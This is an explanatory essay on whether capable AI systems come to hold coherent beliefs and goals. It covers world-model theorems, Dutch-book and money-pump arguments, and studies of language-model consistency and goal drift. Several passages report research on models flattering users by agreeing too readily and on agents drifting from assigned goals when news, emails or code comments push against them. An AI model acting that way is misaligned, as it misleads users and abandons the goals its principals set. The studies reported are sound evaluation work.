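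Real agents don't meet the theorem's strict condition, because they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained had such failures, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This makes the result more believable for imperfect agents, though the environment was very small.

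Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in an accurate model. The agent may not plan with such a model or be able to report what is in it. For example, a robot could act as if the door opens on 30 percent of pushes but say "about half" when asked. The theorem also takes the goals as given. The agent has to perform well at whatever goal it receives, but it doesn't need to have goals of its own, and any it has don't need to be consistent. So in this setting, broad competence forces an agent's choices to fit a single, nearly correct picture of what its actions do, but doesn't similarly constrain what the agent wants.

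The theorem also assumes that the agent sees its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random. The extension gives a looser bound. It also requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that needs only half the best possible success rate could choose between the two results by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing.

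The extension holds even if all states look the same to the agent, an odd feature that Cifuentes discusses. It does so because the goals refer to the real states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly. Success therefore constrains an agent's beliefs only about things that affect whether it succeeds.

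### Beliefs that escape correction

The simplest beliefs that training may leave uncorrected are those a system never acts on. If no task depends on what a model believes about a medieval harvest, reinforcement learning does not penalize a false belief about it, and pretraining corrects the belief only if the harvest comes up in the training text. Long-range forecasts also go uncorrected, and Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead were incoherent.

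Trainers can still push such forecasts toward coherence, because checking them for a Dutch book doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the check as a training reward. But rewarding coherence alone would not make the forecasts accurate, since a model that is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent would pass the check.

Counterfactual claims are harder to correct, because nobody observes what would have happened if a patient had taken a different drug. But an agent that has to cope with changing conditions has an indirect reason to get some of these claims right. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model helps with counterfactual questions, although answering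 them takes further assumptions. An agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment needs less causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that if two things change at the same moment, such an agent can be optimal without knowing which causes the other.

Pretraining does little to correct a system's beliefs about its own motives, since most of the text was written before the system existed. Human raters can tell whether a self-description sounds plausible, but they seldom compare it with what the model does elsewhere. Pres and colleagues treat the match between self-description and behaviour as a separate training target. If a model says it would refuse one request but accept another, testers can check by making both requests. Trainers can then fix a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour, but changing the behaviour may change the model's goals instead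 of correcting its beliefs. Motives are harder to check than behaviour, since a model that helps people because it cares about them could act the same in every test as one that helps because it expects approval.

Text that repeats human errors can teach a model false beliefs. If four out of five documents that mention a home remedy say it works, a model gets the lowest loss by continuing such sentences with "works" four times out of five, whether or not the remedy works. A calibrated model has the same problem, because calibration is measured against a set of questions whose given answers may be wrong.

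Training on text can also reward inconsistency. A model predicts best if it expects forum posts to say a remedy works and medical journals to say it fails. These could count as accurate beliefs about two kinds of writer. But if the model then advises patients according to whether their questions sound more like the forum or the journal, its advice will conflict. The model could form a better belief about the remedy from the clinical trial reports in its training text, but the loss does not penalize it for repeating the worse belief when it predicts a forum post.

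Human raters create another problem when they prefer answers that agree with them. A model may learn to support a claim when the user seems to believe it and to reject the same claim when the user doesn't. Each answer can look reasonable by itself, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too readily.

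Here the training signal rewards inconsistency, at least in the model's answers. The underlying belief may be stable, because a model can hold a correct belief and still give users the answer they want. One remedy is to train models to give the same answer however the user frames the question, but this can fail because always agreeing with the user is also a consistent rule. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

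### Why consistency stays local

Even a system with perfect feedback could not make all its beliefs coherent, because finding every conflict would take too much computation. Coherence requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth, and no procedure can determine in general whether a sentence is one. A mathematician who gives an unproved conjecture a probability of 0.5 is therefore incoherent if the axioms of her theory prove or refute it, even if nobody has found the proof. But according to the entry on Dutch books, a middling probability may be more reasonable than certainty for someone who has no idea whether a claim is a logical truth.

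Restricting the beliefs to simple combinations of yes-or-no statements makes the problem solvable in principle, but solving it can still take far too long. A comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a proof. Suppose an agent sells bets on n claims of the form "p is true, q is false and r is true". Each bet sells for 1 dollar and pays n + 1 dollars if its claim is true. Someone who buys them all spends n dollars, so she is sure of a profit exactly when every possible combination of true and false statements makes at least one claim true. Checking this is as hard as 3SAT, a standard computer science problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. Going through the combinations one by one soon becomes impractical, because 100 yes-or-no statements have about 10³⁰ of them.

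Andrews and Sarkar's method of measuring incoherence also has to cover many more outcomes as the problem grows. They sort each day's stock return into four ranges, which gives 256 possible outcomes over four days and about 10¹⁸ over thirty. These are worst cases, and related beliefs often have a structure that makes conflicts easier to find. More computing power also lets a system check larger groups of beliefs. A capable system will probably reconcile the beliefs it uses together, such as those about a bridge it is designing, but keep conflicting beliefs that no task has brought together.

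## How consistent the beliefs of language models are

Researchers ask a model related questions in separate conversations and compare the answers to find conflicts that the model has never had to reconcile. As Potash recounts, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found in 2024 that language models broke simple rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested forecasting models with ten kinds of consistency check and scored each conflict by how much a trader could earn from it. Andrews and Sarkar note that the more consistent models in these tests also tended to be more accurate.

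Models of that period often broke simple rules of probability. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked seven models how likely various claims were, along with each claim's denial and a more specific version of it. The probabilities of a claim and its denial should add up to 100 percent, but GPT-4o's totals were off by more than 10 points in 59 percent of cases, and those of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 94 percent. GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability only 66 percent of the time, although they counted ties as failures.

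### Many questions about one fact

Smolin and Wilder ran their test on nine models, most of them newer. The test uses some of a model's answers about a case to predict its others. There were 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model answered three prompts about probability and 13 that asked for a decision.

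The measure of the predictions was concordance, roughly the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, weaker ones scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The strongest models also acted at nearly the same probability whether a prompt stated a threshold, the penalty for each error or the terms of a bet.

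These results link capability to having one stable view of a fact. They don't show that a model's views of different facts agree, because all 16 prompts about a case concern the same unknown. The fitted formula also gives each decision prompt its own threshold, so a model can score well despite some inconsistency, such as always betting only when it is more confident than it needs to be. Weaker models' answers also vary more at random, which may account for part of their lower score.

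In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time was under 20 points for these five, but reached 80 points for the least reliable model.

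A drop like this can occur without contradictory beliefs. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and misreading a picture is different from holding conflicting views. Kelly (2026) reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models made significant progress on the exam in about six months. However, the researchers chose their starting questions in May and June 2026 because at least one of five models of the time had failed them, so newer models might have done better on these questions anyway.

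### Questions about related facts

Potash tested whether seven frontier models' answers about different facts obeyed the law of total probability. One item concerns a fictional textile plant that may close. The model reads what several news sources have reported about the plant and how accurate they have been before. In separate conversations, it then estimates how likely the plant is to close, how likely one source is to be a careful one, and how likely the closure would be if that source were careful or careless. The correct chance that the source is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance of closure must be

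0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash measured gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If a model's other answers implied a probability of 0.307 but it said 0.40 when asked directly, the gap would be about 0.41. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that persist from those that appear only with some wordings.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
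|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can exceed the mean gap because it gives more weight to large conflicts and covers only the questions that Potash reworded. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with direct answers that differed on average by less than 2 percentage points from what their other answers implied. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same mean gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them, while Gemini's tended to remain. DeepSeek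 V4-Pro was almost perfectly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

The ranking is rough because the mean gaps come from 90 items and the persistent gaps from 83 comparisons. The persistent gap for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, could plausibly be as high as 0.14. The models also ran at different reasoning settings.

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee against a model's forecasts. They showed 15 models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question about an event in a separate session and repeated the process for 100 combinations of stock and date.

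In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A trader could buy a third of a bet on the small fall and a third of a bet on the small rise, and sell the model a third of a bet on either happening. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps the difference in price:

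(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.0111.

The bets are in thirds because Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at 1. The profit also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. Raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and cutting the highest by the same amount would remove the conflict, and no smaller adjustment would.

The average profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In a typical case, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would therefore mean moving at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical orders).

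Some researchers look for beliefs in a model's internal states instead of its answers. For *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it treats a statement as true. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The estimates for pairs of statements were rarely exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed to make them coherent was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. Some of this coherence may come from the probes, which the researchers trained on statements already labelled true, false or neither.

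### Where the conflicts appear

When Potash stated every probability in the records, most of the questions became calculations and the models were nearly coherent. The gaps grew when the records used words such as "usually" and the claim depended on several other claims. On the hardest items of this kind, the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B alone, Andrews and Sarkar also found that more links between events led to more conflict. Adding questions about what two stocks would do together raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the model's average for one stock. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions, and the sets with tighter logical links still produced more profit.

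Irrelevant remarks had an even larger effect. When Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," some of the notes increased incoherence about tenfold. Random variation doesn't explain the conflicts between the model's answers, because 95 percent of the answers were identical across five attempts and averaging them helped only slightly.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence in the model's answers almost disappeared. The model could apply the rules of probability when the related questions appeared together, as one would expect if it reconciles only the beliefs it uses together. The result doesn't show that its answers would still agree if the questions were later asked separately, and people who use a model for forecasts will rarely ask every related question at once.

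Longer reasoning did not have the same effect in Potash's test. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 40 times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol and was less coherent. Harder questions may both require longer reasoning and cause more conflict, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question. Models were neither more nor less coherent on the wording that led them to reason longer. But Potash ran each model at only one reasoning setting, so making a model reason longer could still help, especially if it used the extra reasoning to check related claims.

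### Coherence from saying little

A model can avoid contradicting itself by committing to very little. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave four small models some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them, and then whether its denial did. If p and q are the probabilities of a "yes" to these two questions, their contradiction score is

max(0, p + q − 1).

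A model that gives both questions a probability of 0.3 scores zero. Qwen2.5-3B averaged only 0.025, but it reached a definite verdict on just 7.4 percent of 204 examples. TinyLlama-1.1B reached one on 79.4 percent and contradicted itself on every example. Low probabilities for both questions are correct when the premises don't determine the answer, so researchers have to check accuracy to tell sensible caution from a failure to reason.

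The tests of frontier models have the same weakness. A model that answered 0.5 to every question in Potash's two-way items would satisfy the law of total probability exactly. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were also among the three most accurate models, so their coherence didn't come from giving uninformative answers.

In Andrews and Sarkar's test, a forecaster who knew nothing about the stock and always gave each of the four ranges a probability of one quarter would be perfectly coherent. The forecaster's average squared error over the 14 events would be 0.214 whatever the stock did, which is within the range of the 15 models' errors. The task therefore gives a model little chance to show that it knows more than this forecaster, and the link between coherence and accuracy might be different on tasks where knowledge matters more.

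Training for coherence can also produce uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained small models to avoid giving a trader guaranteed profits. Conflicts between claims and their denials fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. But in a model with 7 billion parameters, near-perfect coherence came with near-total confidence on most questions, and Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent coherence at that size was just extreme confidence.

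A model's probabilities for a statement and its denial should add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev, a model built to return probabilities, with the general language model Qwen3.8-27B on this test. Jev's totals were off by an average of 0.064. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when its probabilities were taken from the chances of its first word being "yes" or "no", and by 0.122 when it stated them as numbers. Extreme confidence can keep the total close to 1 even when a model is wrong. For example, a model that gives a false claim 0.99 and its denial 0.02 is off by only 0.01. However, Jev's advantage over Qwen's first-word figures remained when the paper compared only answers with similar confidence. The gap between Qwen's two figures shows that comparing models across studies can mislead if the studies measure beliefs in different ways.

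### Whether capability is the cause

More accurate models were generally more coherent in these tests, partly because incoherence itself adds to the squared error. The models also differ in training data, methods and developers, and comparing them at one time cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of capability. Ajavi and colleagues found that preferences did not become more coherent with size, but they note that developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

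GPT-OSS-120B's result is also evidence that coherence doesn't simply rise with capability. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, yet its forecasts were more coherent than those of later, stronger models in the same test, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's accuracy on a task seems to predict its coherence on that task better than its general ability does.

Testing the same model before and after training gives stronger evidence about causes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 52,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-calibrated confidence, but not consistency. On Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, violations fell by 15 percent overall, although conflicts between forecasts for a statement and its negation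 got worse. This supports the idea that correcting prediction errors also makes beliefs more consistent. But the effect was modest and came from training one small model to forecast, so it may not carry over to other ways of making models more capable.

Better text prediction could even preserve some conflicts, such as advice about a home remedy that varies with the style of the question. Suppose half the writers in a model's training text believe in the remedy and half doubt it, but the believers write 80 percent of the informal posts and the doubters write 80 percent of the formal ones. Dragonevskiy proves that, in such cases, a perfect predictor of the text would give the remedy a probability of 0.8 after an informal question and 0.2 after a formal one. If these probabilities were prices, a trader could buy at 0.2, sell at 0.8 and keep 0.6 whether or not the remedy worked.

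A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove this conflict, because the predictions are already the best possible. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found conflicts between their answers to different wordings of the same question, and between their answers to a claim and its denial. These conflicts would let someone betting against the model make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15. The worst conflict came from the largest model, on facts it was uncertain about.

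## What inconsistent goals cost an agent

A trader can profit from an agent's conflicting preferences as well as from its conflicting probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. The agent starts with A and pays the trader $1 to swap it for C. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. The agent prefers what it gets in each trade, but after three trades it has A again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

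The conclusion that inconsistent goals persist depends on the fifth premise of the argument about reality and goals, which is that no process puts a system at a disadvantage for having inconsistent goals. Money pumps are the standard reason for doubting this premise.

### From losses to a utility function

Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a short version of the argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Other agents add to the losses because they gain by finding and exploiting such flaws. Omohundro thinks markets and natural selection make agents more rational, but only by selecting against flaws that a competitor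 is currently exploiting. An AI that could examine its own design would have a reason to remove the other flaws too, if doing so took few resources.

The inference relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, which sets four conditions on preferences. Two are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to the same lottery with B in place of A. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will trade B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and keep B when that chance is large enough.

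The theorem includes nothing about losses, so Omohundro needs two further claims. The first is that breaking any of the conditions exposes an agent to a sure loss, and the second is that a capable agent will remove whatever exposes it. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post on his paper, objects to the second claim on the grounds that an agent open to exploitation won't necessarily be driven to become a utility maximizer.

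The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the first claim also has a gap, because nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of disaster and also a penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it isn't guaranteed to lose.

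### Seeing the trap coming

The agent in the opening example never looks ahead. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance, and that the dealer will leave if it refuses one. It can predict that if it held B, it would pay 1 to get A. Accepting B would therefore leave it with A and 3 less than it started with, so it stops once it has C. It has paid 1 for something it prefers to A, so it has lost nothing by its own ranking.

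Some dealers can still exploit an agent that foresees their offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter test, in which the agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing the whole problem beforehand. A dealer can do this to the same agent by announcing three offers at the start. First, the agent can pay 1 to keep A and end the dealing. If it doesn't pay, the dealer will offer to swap A for B at no charge. If it refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C.

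The agent predicts that it would accept C at the last step. Its real choice at the second step is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. The first choice is then between A less 1 and B, so it pays. In effect, it pays 1 to protect itself from its own later choices, though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. It could resolve to do that, but keeping the resolution would mean turning down C at the last step, when it prefers C to A.

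### Gaps instead of cycles

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the argument's treatment of completeness. He points out that no theorem shows agents must maximize expected utility or risk a sure loss. The Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar (A+) to B. If it still has no preference between A+ and B, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

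A dealer could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar, and swaps them for the album because it has no preference against doing so. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it likes less than the egg and the dollar it started with. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This goes against none of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

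Thornley proves that a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down won't make an agent act against its preferences, provided the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose an agent turns down X to get a later choice between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against a preference only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X for two worse options.

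The policy would also stop the cycle among A, B and C, but only by making the agent act against one of its preferences. After trading A for C, the agent would have to refuse B, which it prefers to C, because it ranks B below the A it gave up. The policy is therefore a good defence of an agent that has no view on some comparisons, but a poor defence of one whose views contradict each other. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume complete preferences. But the dealer's three announced steps only require the agent to rank the few options on offer, so gaps elsewhere in its preferences would not protect it.

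Critics doubt that incomplete preferences would last even under such a policy. An agent that refuses the egg after giving up A+ acts as if it preferred the album to the egg. Over many choices, the policy could fill one gap in the agent's preferences after another, and the order of the offers would determine how each gap is filled. Bales, who wants to predict what advanced AI will do rather than how it will decide, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down.

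A cautious agent, which trades only for things it strictly prefers, can also miss gains. Suppose it holds A and can get A+, which it prefers, only by accepting B first. It doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it will refuse B and never reach A+. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule under which an agent compares whole plans. Such an agent could accept B as a step towards A+ and get the gain without completing its preferences.

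John Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function. Wentworth had earlier argued that nobody could exploit such a committee, but Soares replied that its members would make contracts with one another and so complete its preferences. Suppose one member cares about eggs and the other about albums, and each can veto any trade. One trade would help the album member greatly and hurt the egg member slightly, and another would do the reverse. Each trade would be vetoed on its own, but the members could agree to accept both and both be better off. After enough of these agreements, the committee would trade eggs for albums at a fixed rate. This is a plausible route to complete preferences for a system with competing aims, but it doesn't apply when a gap in preferences comes from missing information, because there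 are then no members to bargain with each other.

### How strong the pressure is

A flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm until someone or something exploits it. Bales notes that an exploiter has to know the preferences, want to profit from them and have the right goods to trade. He adds that people usually exploit others in different ways, such as by lying to them or knowing more about the stock market. Even perfect consistency doesn't protect an agent against those methods, so developers might do better to teach a system about finance than to remove the last cycles from its preferences.

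Consistency also has disadvantages. Choosing the option with the highest expected utility takes an impractical amount of computation if an agent distinguishes finely between outcomes. A more intelligent agent may notice more differences between outcomes, and so have more preferences that can conflict. Bales cites an observation that many animals come closer to the conditions of expected utility theory than people do. If an agent with cyclic preferences builds a consistent successor, the successor must lack one of those preferences, so it might pay to get A instead of C although its maker prefers C.

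Bales concludes that advanced AI will probably come closer to consistency than it otherwise would, especially in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. He thinks this alone predicts little about behaviour, because a utility function can fit any series of actions.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argues that the pressure on an agent to become more consistent must have some finite strength, which only evidence about particular systems could establish. A household robot that ran on a huge number of fixed if-then rules might tidy reliably without facing any such pressure, because none of its rules would lead it to examine the others. Buyers might even prefer a less single-minded system, since one that relentlessly pursued a slightly wrong goal could do more harm. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who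 predictably follow rules to people who advance the company's success in unexpected ways.

An attempted repair can also fail. Grace imagines an agent that ranks apples above bananas, bananas equal to oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because bananas, oranges and pears are now equal, but apples rank above bananas and below pears. Grace thinks failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but doesn't know.

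### Wasted work

Omohundro's driver loses time and fuel even without a dealer. An AI agent similarly wastes effort if it writes code for speed, deletes it for safety and then writes it again. Long tasks give agents more chances to do this, and agents do waste a good deal of effort on them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 command-line tasks. A large fraction of the total cost was spent on the final hour of runs that never solved the task, though many runs were still making progress.

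Agents also spoil finished work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on example runs of different lengths. Longer examples made the agents more persistent, which helped them recover from errors. But on one text-editing task, an agent trained with twice the horizon succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts instead of 5, and averaged 23 rounds per attempt instead of 13. On a web-scraping task, agents often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting fault and broke the script while trying to fix it. Eight attempts are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the failed runs show how it happens.

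An agent can waste work without having conflicting goals. In one training run that *T1* (2026) describes, a mismatched setting caused 98.3 percent of attempts to summarize an agent's full history to fail. The agents then repeated work they had already completed, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone who saw only the length of such a run might think that the agent was doing useful extra work, or that the reward favoured repetition.

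*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that researchers often group together as "goal drift", an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. In one, the goal is missing from the agent's later context. In the other, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of which object the goal refers to, which is closer to a mistaken belief than to a conflict between goals. Memory limits don't seem to explain every breakdown. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which every model running a simulated vending-machine business had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the model's context window was.

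### Goal drift in long-running agents

To test for drift more directly, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change. A drift score of 0 meant that the model invested as it did without this pressure, and 1 was the maximum. When the goal was stated simply, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. A more forceful statement of the goal reduced drift in every case.

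*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test over 30 steps and found that newer models resisted the same pressure almost completely. But several of them drifted when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already strayed from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 stayed resilient throughout. In another version, the assigned goal changed from low emissions to high profits partway through. Most models recognized the change and put new money into profitable companies, but many kept the low-emission shares they should have sold, so their portfolios served two goals at once.

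In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing instruction to favour one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and used comments in the code to argue for the opposite value. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to favour efficiency at first, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it was breaking it in all ten runs. It hardly drifted when the instruction favoured security. This differs from always putting security first, which would be a stable ranking even if the user disliked it. The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke either instruction, although in another test Haiku drifted towards privacy and Grok drifted away from it.

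More recent models stay on task for far longer when nobody is trying to distract them. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built 3D browser games from scratch, using around a thousand model calls per game. A language model reviewed a sample of each agent's steps and judged that between 96 and 100 percent still served the task for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. On the largest games, Kimi K3's figure was 84.5 percent in the first quarter of the run but at least 94 percent in each later quarter, so it did not drift from the goal over time. Most of its lapses concerned how it was supposed to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan.

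Drift under direct pressure has clearly fallen since 2025. The game-building result is harder to compare, because it involved no opposing pressure. The review could also have missed some drift, because the reviewer judged sampled steps. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift can emerge gradually from actions that each look plausible.

### Training for steady pursuit

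Reinforcement learning on long tasks can penalize inconsistency even when no one exploits the agent. An agent that keeps switching between two designs earns no reward if neither works by the deadline. But the reward often comes only at the end, after hundreds or thousands of calls, and doesn't show which step went wrong. *DeLoop* (2026) gets a more exact signal from the agent's own behaviour. When an agent repeats an action and later escapes the loop, training treats the action that got it out as the one it should have taken earlier. This can teach an agent to break out of loops, but only if it recovered in at least some runs.

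A reward also covers only the goals involved in the same task. Trainers might reward a system for putting speed before safety in one task, safety before beauty in a second, and beauty before speed in a third. The system could follow each ranking consistently, and its preferences would still form a cycle. As with beliefs, training would penalize the conflict only if some task involved all three goals.

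Trainers with a written specification can give a model two cases that the specification treats alike and penalize it for treating them differently. This feedback can be frequent and precise. In one of Saebo and colleagues' tests, a program only had to check whether the agent's code made user records anonymous, and trainers could base a penalty on a check like that. But the specification itself has to be consistent, because if two of its rules conflict and it doesn't rank them, different graders may reward different choices.

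A model that follows a rule in one test can also drift from its goal in another. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and the opposite goal in a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, yet it drifted readily in other tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on this test but resisted drift better than Qwen. Training a model to rank instructions correctly may therefore do little to keep it pursuing the right goal over a long task.

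### Competition between systems

Developers keep and improve the systems that perform best, and customers can abandon those that waste their money. Bales agrees that this selection should make AI systems somewhat harder to exploit, but gives examples of successful competitors with inconsistent preferences. Many company boards, for instance, decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks Z above X above Y, Bob ranks X above Y above Z, and Carol ranks Y above Z above X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Democracies can produce similar cycles as governments change. Since these institutions still succeed, either their inconsistency causes only small losses or voting has benefits that outweigh them. A board can also limit the damage by refusing to reopen settled questions, much as Thornley's agent refuses options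 worse than those it gave up.

AI systems compete on overall performance, and consistency is only one part of that. When people compared the games in Bai and colleagues' test without knowing which system had built them, GPT-6 Astra had an expected win rate of 69 percent against an average opponent, and Kimi K3 had 26 percent. Yet Kimi K3 stayed on task almost as well, and the two systems' games scored about the same on tests of their code. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to how the agents checked their work, because GPT-6 Astra spent much more of its effort testing the running game. Once systems are steady enough to finish their tasks, competition between them may do little to make their goals more consistent.

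### What the feedback identifies

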